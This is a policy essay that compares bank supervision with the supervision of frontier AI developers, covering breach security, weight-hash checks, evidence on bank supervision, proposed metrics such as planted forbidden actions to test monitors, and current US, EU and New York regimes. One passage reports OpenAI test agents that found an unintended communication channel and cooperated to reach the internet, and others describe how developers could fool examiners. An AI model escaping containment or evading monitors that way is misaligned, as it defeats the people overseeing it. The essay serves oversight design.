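Copying the banks' definition of confidential information could make AI developers less open than they are now. A developer might refuse to publish a test result because the supervisor had asked for the test and the result was therefore arguably "derived from" supervision. An AI law should state that a developer can always publish its own test results, except details that would help an attacker, and that supervisory secrecy never excuses it from a duty to publish.

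### The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency

Wills warns that supervisors' access to company information may make them a target for hackers. Hackers breached the OCC, which oversees more than 1,000 banks. From about May 2023, they read emails in more than 100 of its accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, according to Banking Dive. They had access to roughly 150,000 emails.

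The intruders got in through an account with administrator privileges, which let them open other people's mailboxes. According to the OCC's letter to bank chief executives, Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and told the agency on February 11, 2025. The OCC shut the intruders out the next day, about 21 months after they began reading its email.

On February 26, the OCC said publicly that it had no indication that the breach had affected the financial sector. On April 8, it told Congress that the breached emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances (OCC, 2025). Its acting head said that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to the breach. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that some banks learned how serious it was only from the press. Banks regularly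 give the OCC assessments of weak points in their own computer networks, though it was unclear whether the intruders had seen any.

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Bank of America stopped sending some information electronically. Citigroup did not, and a source told Banking Dive that the bank had never routinely emailed classified information. Citigroup was also under an OCC order, which may have made it less willing to withhold information. Although examiners working inside the banks kept their access, David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' action signaled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them.

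In June 2025 four trade groups asked the Treasury to let firms keep sensitive data on their own systems, where examiners could read it but not easily copy it (SIFMA, 2025). The groups complained that some examiners had kept asking for data through the usual channels after banks had disconnected. They also reported that banks received about 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. A quarter of the later requests duplicated those of other agencies, so regulators were storing more copies than they needed.

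The regulators accepted part of this in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank identify documents such as network diagrams or detailed results of simulated attacks as highly sensitive. Examiners then consider reading them at the bank or on the bank's own systems. They can still take copies if their superiors agree that the supervisory record needs them.

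The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that this promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce, while a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours. The 72 hours also start only after the agency has worked out which banks the breach affected. The OCC was still working that out in April 2025, two months after discovering its breach, so the promise might not have helped. An AI law should count the time from when the supervisor discovers a breach, and require the supervisor to warn every developer whose information might be involved.

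### Keeping weights on the developer's machines

A similar breach at an AI supervisor could be much worse if it exposed a model's weights. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in less than an hour over a connection of one gigabit per second. The OCC's intruders had access for 21 months. A stolen model also stays useful until better ones are widely available, whereas an email about a bank's cash position soon goes out of date.

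Suppose each of six developers has a 2 percent chance of losing its model weights to thieves in a given year, and a supervisor holding copies of all six models has the same chance. The yearly risk to each model then doubles to about 4 percent, and a single break-in at the supervisor could expose all six.

The weights should stay on company premises, as they would under the proposal to inspect them only there. This avoids extra copies and saves the supervisor from buying the expensive hardware needed to run the models. Most examinations would not require direct access to the weights, because examiners can send questions to a model that the developer is running and record the answers.

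But "premises" is a poor way to define the rule, because a developer may keep its weights in a cloud company's data center hundreds of miles from its offices. The law should require examiners to work in a secure room on machines the developer controls. Those machines could limit how much data leaves through the examiners' connection. At one gigabyte a day, which is plenty for notes and test scores, copying the 400-gigabyte model would take more than a year. The limit would also protect the developer from a dishonest examiner.

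Inspecting a model on the developer's machines makes cheating easier, because the company could show examiners a safer version than the one its staff use. To prevent this, the developer could give the supervisor a cryptographic hash of the weights when it first uses a model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. Examiners could recalculate the hash on a server they chose at random from those running the model. They would have to bring their own software, because a dishonest company could program its own to display the expected hash.

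The company might also record the examiners' questions and train its next model to answer them well. The law could forbid this, but violations would be hard to detect, so examiners should write new questions for each important test.

Test results need a different rule from weights. The supervisor should keep its own copies of scores, incident logs and written conclusions, because otherwise it might be unable to prove in court what its examiners had seen. Prompts that defeat safeguards are more dangerous, and it could store them on computers with no internet connection or leave them with the developer under a legal duty to preserve them. The trade groups prefer summaries to detailed records. Summaries would be adequate for a chief executive's succession plan, but a summary of a million agent sessions could easily leave out the few that mattered.

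Even with these precautions, hackers might break into the supervisor's systems, and developers would then have a good reason to stop sending reports. A developer with something to hide could also use the breach as an excuse. The law should let developers suspend electronic transfers after a breach only if they give examiners the same information in person, within a day, on the developers' own machines.

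## Evidence on whether bank supervision reduces risk

Economists disagree about whether supervision makes banks safer, even though banks give supervisors sensitive information and a great deal of staff time. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) cites critics who think supervisors often miss risks, or make crises more expensive by leaving failing banks open too long. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed under supervision in 2023. So did the German payments company Wirecard in 2020, although officials fully supervised only its banking subsidiary.

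However, economists writing for Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, think it is nearly impossible to tell from one bank's failure whether its supervisors did their job, because a prudent bank with good supervisors can still fail through bad luck. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need data on many banks and some way to estimate how those banks would have done with less supervision.

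### Why a simple comparison misleads

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that Federal Reserve staff spent two to three times as many hours on the banks with the worst supervisory ratings as on highly rated ones.

When supervisors spend more time on riskier banks, comparing banks by hours of supervision can hide its benefits. Suppose supervisors spend 3,000 hours a year on a risky bank and cut its bad loans from 6 percent of the total to 4 percent. They spend 1,000 hours on a safe bank, where 2 percent of loans are bad. The bank with more supervision still has twice the share of bad loans. Hirtle and colleagues found the same misleading pattern when they compared hours with results without correcting for this problem, as banks that received more hours had more bad loans and less stable profits.

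Researchers therefore look for banks that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their own risk.

### Adding and removing supervisors

The Federal Reserve's twelve districts have kept their boundaries since 1913, while banks have grown unevenly. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $26 billion bank could therefore be the most important in one district and a minor one in another. Hirtle and colleagues found that roughly the top five banks in each district got more than twice the supervisory hours expected for their size, complexity and condition.

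The economists matched these banks with similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts and compared the two groups from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and steadier profits. The difference in bad loans was larger in downturns. They estimate that a 20 percent increase in supervisory hours protects a bank about as well as another 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The two groups had nearly the same capital ratios, so those ratios alone would not have shown the improvement.

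The main weakness is that the ranks were not assigned at random. A bank that dominates its region may have more loyal customers or better managers, and matching can only partly correct for that. Hirtle and colleagues also could not tell what the supervisors did with the extra hours. The top-ranked banks did not receive significantly more formal findings and were not significantly more likely to have a chief risk officer.

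A much bigger change in supervision happened by accident in the 1980s. A regional office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings institutions (mainly home lenders) in five southern states. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas, largely because Dallas had better air connections. Of its 48 supervisory staff, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them. Normal supervision did not return until 1986, when other districts lent 250 people for six weeks of examinations.

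Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the federally chartered institutions in this district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same federal rules. Without supervisors, the district's institutions moved an extra 3.5 percent of their assets, on average, into risky property loans and investments. By the end of 1985 the figure was above 7 percent. They also grew 15 to 21 percent more than institutions elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because accounting devices hid a fall in their core capital. The extra risk-taking stopped once the borrowed supervisors arrived.

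Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri. Neither state produced much oil, so the collapse in oil prices is unlikely to explain the pattern, even though the district included Texas. Similar commercial banks in the district had different supervisors and did not take the same risks.

This is the most convincing evidence that supervision restrains banks, but it comes from unusual conditions. Congress had just allowed savings institutions to make new kinds of risky loans, and many had almost no capital left to lose. The study also shows what happens when supervision nearly disappears, which is different from adding one examiner to a team of nine. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion. They calculated the extra failures from how much the same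 kinds of assets had raised the odds of failure in other districts, rather than observing them directly.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) bears more directly on how many examiners to hire. It uses the Federal Reserve's records of the hours spent supervising about 770 banking groups from 1998 to 2014. To separate the effect of supervision from the effect of risk, it uses three reasons, other than a bank's own risk, why supervisors might spend more or fewer hours on it. Other banks in its district might need more attention, it might be among the district's largest, or it might be a healthy small bank that had just been examined and did not need another examination for two years.

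They estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank cuts its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the riskiest banks, the reduction is about 8 points. "Severe stress" here means failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings. Supervisors choose those ratings, so a bank that gets more attention could receive a better one without becoming safer. The effect was similarly large when the economists looked at very low profits instead, so the ratings probably do not explain all of it. The estimate also relies on a model of how supervisors divide their time.

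Eisenbach and colleagues also found a drawback to concentrating on the largest firms. After 2008 the Federal Reserve hired more supervisors but moved so many hours to large banks that banks with less than $10 billion in assets got over 20 percent fewer hours than before, after allowing for size and risk. The economists calculated that the shift increased risk at small banks by more than it reduced risk at large ones. The shift may still have been the right choice, since the failure of a large bank does far more damage. An AI supervisor with 60 researchers would face the same problem whenever it moved ten of them to one developer.

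### Making banks admit their losses

Supervisors can differ in strictness even when they apply identical rules. At many state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the same banks under both kinds of examiner from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners were nearly twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. While they were in charge, banks reported higher capital ratios, lower profits and more bad loans.

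The rise in bad loans seems to contradict Hirtle and colleagues, who found that supervision reduced them. The likely explanation is that strict examiners first make a bank report bad loans it already has. Over many years, closer supervision may lead the bank to make fewer bad loans. A supervisor who judged success by bad loans alone could therefore mistake more honest reporting for a failure of supervision.

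Every bank in the rotation was supervised, so Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of strictness, not of supervision itself. The banks were also mostly small, and most were healthy because the rotation left out any bank rated worse than 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The changes in their accounts were small, and some banks improved their figures shortly before the federal examiners came. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states with lenient examiners, but those states could have differed in other ways.

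On-site inspections in Portugal had a more visible effect on lending. Banks sometimes keep lending to a company that cannot repay, a practice called zombie lending, because cutting it off would force them to record a loss. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, studied large-scale inspections of Portuguese banks' loans. The inspections were in 2012 and 2013, after the country's bailout, according to Central Banking's *Tough inspections help cut zombie lending, paper finds*. An inspected bank became 20 percent less likely to refinance zombie companies, which then defaulted.

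But Bonfim and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the banks changed their lending only in the industries that inspectors had examined. This seriously limits what one inspection can do, because a bank whose loans to builders were checked could go on propping up hotels. The inspections were also a special exercise during a crisis, so ordinary ones might have less effect.

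The Bank of Italy has chosen small banks to inspect partly at random, which guards against misleading comparisons better than any kind of matching. Andrea Passalacqua and colleagues found in 2020 that inspected banks reclassified more of their loans as bad, cut lending to weak companies and later lent more to productive ones. Small Italian banks are very different from JPMorgan Chase, but choosing inspections partly at random would be useful to an AI supervisor.

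In a recent study of American banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervisors made troubled banks recognize more losses and closed them sooner, which reduced the deposit insurer's costs. These effects limit the damage from a bank failure, but they do not show that strictness prevents failures.

Correia and colleagues also found that supervisors accurately foresaw most bank failures. Their accuracy is less impressive because simple figures from banks' public accounts were also good predictors. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) showed this for failures between 1863 and 2024. Failing banks typically had rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing reliance on expensive borrowing. Supervisors probably add more by acting on such warning signs than by spotting them.

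### The cost in lending and growth

A supervisor could make any bank safe by stopping it from lending, so the effect on lending matters as much as the effect on risk. Hirtle and colleagues found no significant difference in growth between banks with more supervision and banks with less. In one version of the comparison, the banks with more supervision grew 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more slowly, but this gap could have been due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues found that loan growth did not change when a stricter examiner took over.

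Strict supervision can also hurt borrowers. Correia and colleagues found that strictness in a crisis can reduce lending, and most of the earlier American studies that Hirtle and colleagues review linked tougher standards to slower loan growth or stricter terms for borrowers. The Portuguese inspections pushed some companies into default, though many of them might have failed later anyway.

The best evidence from the euro area since the ECB took over supervision in 2014 is a 2020 study by Carlo Altavilla and colleagues, who used loan records from 15 European credit registers. They found that ECB supervision reduced lending to the riskiest companies and increased it to companies with no overdue loans. They attributed this mainly to the ECB's larger and better-qualified staff. However, the ECB also carried out a special review of banks' loans and cut interest rates in 2014, so it is hard to tell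 how much of the change came from supervision.

On balance, bank supervision seems to affect which borrowers get loans more than how much banks lend in total, at least outside a crisis. Supervision could disrupt AI developers more, because a bank that turns down one borrower can lend to another, while a developer that has to delay its best model for three months may have nothing equally good to sell.

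### Little evidence on the very largest banks

None of the American studies isolates the effect of supervision on the eight banking groups in the Federal Reserve's program. Hirtle and colleagues had to leave out the biggest banks because they had no similar banks to compare them with, and the largest top-ranked bank in their study had just under $100 billion in assets. The rotation that Agarwal and colleagues studied excluded banks above $10 billion supervised jointly by the Federal Reserve and a state. Eisenbach and colleagues included banks of all sizes above $1 billion, but eight groups make up only about 1 percent of their sample.

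There is also little evidence on whether a team that follows a bank all year does better than examiners who visit once a year. Hirtle and colleagues come closest, because the supervisory hours they studied include meetings and monitoring as well as examinations, but they could not separate the effects of each. The Portuguese and Italian studies cover only inspections. A direct test at the largest American banks would be almost impossible because they all have dedicated teams. The evidence that bank supervision reduces risk is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the dedicated, year-round teams that Wills and Bennett want to copy.

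Each of these American studies had at least one author who worked for the Federal Reserve. This does not make the results wrong, and Eisenbach and colleagues reported an unflattering result about the shift to large banks. But outsiders cannot easily check work that relies on confidential ratings and time records. An AI supervisor should give independent researchers secure access to its records from the start.

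### What an AI supervisor could measure

Researchers have plenty of data on bad loans because every bank has some each year, but bank failures are much rarer. In the data Eisenbach and colleagues used, about 0.5 percent of banking groups failed each year, or roughly 27 over the whole period. If each of six AI developers had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would take about 900 years for 27 catastrophes to occur.

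An AI supervisor could not count catastrophes to show that it was preventing them, because they would be too rare, and nobody would want it to wait for enough data. Bank researchers have a milder version of this problem. Hirtle and colleagues studied bad loans and unstable profits partly because bank failures were too rare in their sample. An AI supervisor could likewise track intermediate outcomes that should make a catastrophe less likely and that change often enough to measure.

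| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of forbidden actions | Plant examples in test sessions and count how many the company's monitors catch | The company may learn to recognize the planted examples |
| Time to shut down a model | Hold unannounced drills | A drill may be easier than a real emergency |
| Resistance to misuse | Count the hours an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards | Experts also get better, so they must test old and new models together |
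| Accuracy of reports | Repeat a random sample of the company's tests | Both sets of tests may miss the same danger |
| Lasting repairs | Check whether old problems return in the next model | The company may fix the easy problems first |
| Early discovery | Count how often the company finds a serious incident before its victims do | Some victims never notice |

Planted examples avoid the difficulty that Agarwal and colleagues found with bad loans, because the supervisor knows how many planted examples there are to find. If monitors caught 600 of 1,000 last year and 850 of 1,000 this year, they have improved, regardless of how many real incidents the company reported.

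Developers also improve their monitors for their own reasons, so the supervisor could not attribute the whole improvement to its examinations. To estimate their effect, it could use the Italian method and choose at random which safeguards to examine first. Suppose six developers each have twelve similar safeguards. Examiners review 36 of the 72 in the first year and the rest in the second. If detection rises from 60 to 85 percent for the first group and from 60 to 75 percent for the second, the examinations probably account for about 10 points of the first group's 25-point increase.

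The supervisor would need many tests to be confident of that. With 1,000 independent tests of each group before and after the examinations, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 16 points. With only 100, it would run from about −7 to 27, so the examinations might have achieved nothing. Tests of the same safeguard would also tend to succeed or fail together, which would widen both intervals. The supervisor should never leave an urgent weakness unexamined for the sake of an experiment, so it should choose at random which safeguards to examine only among those of similar importance.

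Such a comparison could also understate the supervisor's effect. A developer that expects an examination of one monitor may improve all of them, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. The Portuguese banks, however, changed only the lending that inspectors had checked. If AI developers behaved the same way, the experiment would work well, but the supervisor would have to examine far more of each company's work.

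The supervisor should also measure the downsides of its work, for example by recording how many days it delayed each release and whether the delay led to a repair. It should record the hours its staff spend on each developer, because two of the best American studies would have been impossible without the Federal Reserve's time records. Some measurements should start before supervision does, so that people can tell whether a 40-minute shutdown, for example, is an improvement.

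The hardest problem is showing that these outcomes are related to catastrophes. Kandrac and Schlusche could check that risky property loans made savings institutions more likely to fail, because hundreds of institutions had failed. An AI supervisor could check whether developers whose monitors missed more planted examples went on to have more break-ins. That would be useful to know, but it would not show whether the same monitors could stop a model that was deliberately evading them.

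## How much of this exists for AI developers today

Under the main American, British and EU arrangements, no AI developer is supervised the way the largest banks are. The table shows the position in December 2026. Every feature below the first row applies to large banks in the United States and the euro area.

| | EU AI Office | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US testing center (CAISI) | UK AI Security Institute |
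|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | First agreements August 2024 | November 2023 |
| Coverage | General-purpose models on the EU market | Developers above a compute threshold | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | Companies that agree | Companies that agree |
| Standing team for each firm | Not required | No | No | No | No |
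| Routine reports | Mostly through a voluntary code | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | By agreement | By agreement |
| Examination on demand | Yes, under certain conditions | No | No | No | No |
| Binding findings | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None | None |
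| Confidentiality | Set by law | Set by law | Set by law | By agreement | By agreement |
| Funding by fees | No | No | Yes | No | No |

### The EU's AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand a developer's technical documents. If these are not enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then request that the developer repair, restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

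For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of that developer's revenue.

The AI Office still has less access than a bank supervisor, which can inspect a bank without suspecting a problem or finding a gap in its documents. Much of the office's regular information comes through a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it send the office a risk report on each of their most capable new models and agree to report a theft of model weights within five days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, but it must still obey the Act, though it can choose another way to show that it does.

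### New York's office inside a financial regulator

The final text of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), places the state's AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The department employs experienced bank examiners, but the act does not let the AI office examine a developer. The office has no right to enter the company, question its staff or see the test records behind a report. It can write rules and add reporting requirements, a broad power that California's law does not give its agency. Requiring developers to hand over test records would bring New York closer to supervision, but a court might strike down a rule creating inspections because the legislature never mentioned them.

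The office borrows most clearly from bank supervision in its funding, since large developers must share its costs. They must also register, and the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it doesn't. A developer that went a year without registering would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs, which is too little to deter a large company.

New York has mostly been setting up its oversight office so far. Spangler (2026) reported on September 21 in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. The office opened its registration site on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to use it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James,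 announced a separate unit to sue companies that break the law. New York is preparing to collect reports and punish false ones, but it will have trouble telling which reports are false.

Hochul has also announced a state center for independent testing of frontier models, as Spangler reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). The center could supply technical skills that a financial regulator lacks, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the center their models.

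The office may not hear about many incidents either. Under the act, a developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. It must report other harm only if the harm comes from a "catastrophic risk," which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report when a model deceives it to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California defines reportable incidents the same way.

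The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not qualify as an incident that must be reported. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could argue that the agents had not deceived it in the sense the law requires. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report if the thief just kept them for later.

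The quarterly summaries are more promising because they cover the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer writes them and can ask the office for a less frequent schedule. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that developers consider asking for one.

Being part of a financial regulator could also help New York share its confidential AI reports with other states, which Narayan proposes doing through a platform that financial regulators already use. The larger uncertainty is whether the law will survive. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and lawyers at DWT think New York's and California's could be prime targets.

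### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government's AI testing center access to major new models before and after release. The center, part of the Commerce Department, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff can find dangers that a company has missed but cannot make the company fix them. The British institute also relies on companies' consent.

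This makes access easy to lose. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The British institute had no legal right to see the models.

Officials at the American center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, reports that the center is tiny, has no permanent leader, and no longer publishes its research.

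### How the federal government held up releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with the government approving access customer by customer. Stan (2026) reported the request on June 26 in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

In late July, officials were writing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really refuse (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The administration finished the framework in August. The order behind it asks companies to give the government previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

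CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published its framework. Tucker (2026) also found, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the process were confidential.

Accounts differ on how much force the government has used. The news reports describe requests, while ARI accuses the administration of "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." In practice the difference may be small, because a developer that wants federal contracts or fears an investigation has good reason to treat a White House request as an order. But because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a company that refused.

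### Why this is discretion without the rest of supervision

The government may have had good reasons for these delays. If a model can find flaws in payment software, a few weeks' delay gives banks time to patch them. An informal request is also much faster than creating a new agency.

Bank supervisors have discretion, but they have to defend their conclusions to colleagues. Suppose officials supervising AI developers worked the same way. If they thought a new model was too helpful to hackers, they might test it and then send the developer a letter requiring the model to refuse 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests. The developer could improve its safeguards, ask for another test, or appeal.

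Suppose an official telephones the developer and asks it to limit the model to twenty customers. The company does not know whether better safeguards, a different customer list or friendlier relations with the White House would get the limit lifted. A competitor with a similar model learns nothing about what it should fix. If the government later lets that competitor release its model freely, no outsider can check whether the second model was safer or its maker had better connections. An auditor like the GAO would have no standard for comparing the two decisions.

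The government also learns less than a supervisor would. A preview shows officials what a model can do, but not how well the company guards its weights or whether managers overruled the safety team. And a hold on releases would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

The White House could fix part of this without Congress by publishing its criteria and a short reason for each delay, while keeping its test questions private. Congress could also write some of the criteria into law. Spangler describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. Companies could prepare for that requirement, and a court could check whether they had met it.

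### The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan for a federal law that would combine public supervision with private verification. Each developer subject to the law would publish a safety framework on five dangers: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The developer would have to explain how it tests for each danger and what result would make it act.

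California and New York let companies set their own standards in these frameworks. Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, and no revision could reduce the margin of safety. This would stop companies from lobbying the standards down, but the regulator would have to be able to compare the margins of the old and new standards, which is hard because AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. If the regulator replaced a written biology test with a laboratory trial, for example, it would struggle to show which standard protected the public better.

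ARI separates two questions that examiners would ask about a framework. If a developer promises to review 5 percent of its agents' sessions, examiners would ask whether it does so and whether 5 percent is enough. Private firms could eventually answer the first question, but ARI would always leave the second to the government.

At first, officials would do all the work. Federal testers would evaluate the models, while a dedicated team based on the Federal Reserve's would examine each developer's practices. They might find, respectively, that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had not responded, or that the company had skipped its own tests.

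Private verifiers would come in one danger at a time, once the regulator certified that enough competent firms existed. Six developers and five dangers would make 30 subjects to examine in each cycle.

| Phase | Who checks that developers follow their frameworks | Examinations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government | 30 by the government |
| 2 | The government and a private firm the developer chooses | 30 by the government, 30 by private firms |
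| 3 | One private firm the developer chooses and one the government assigns | Up to 60 by private firms, plus a government share |

Even in the last phase, the government would do some examinations for every danger, so at least five in this example. A large disagreement between two examiners would prompt a review, which should discourage developers from choosing a lenient firm. This check would not catch a problem that both examiners missed.

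Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and the law would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. With a cap of 25 percent, a firm that did no other work would need at least four of the six developers as clients. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict job moves between developers and their public or private examiners. Verifiers could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was repeating their work, but would lose it once the government relied on them. Passing an examination would never protect a developer from being sued.

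The quarterly reports on research automation would go to the government in confidence. ARI wants them to show whether people have enough time and information to check an AI system's work, and can step in before the company uses it. The government would publish combined figures and could examine a developer whose report looked wrong. No company would face a penalty merely for reporting bad news truthfully, which should encourage companies to be candid.

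Like bank supervision, ARI would have a standing team, government examinations, confidential reports and binding orders. Private firms would do much of the routine checking, and the government could also send them to investigate a suspicious report.

Counting reviewed sessions is a reasonable job to delegate to private firms, but supervisors learn how a company works partly by doing dull checks like this, and they need that knowledge to judge whether its framework is good enough. If private firms did nearly all the checking, officials would know the company mainly through those firms' reports. The government should keep more than the minimum share of the checking, especially for automated research and loss of control, where standards are least settled.

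ARI's plan also gives the regulator a stronger power than its 72-hour emergency orders. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. That puts safety first, but a regulator could keep a model off the market by prolonging the dispute. These pauses, too, should have a deadline, and developers should be able to appeal them to a judge.
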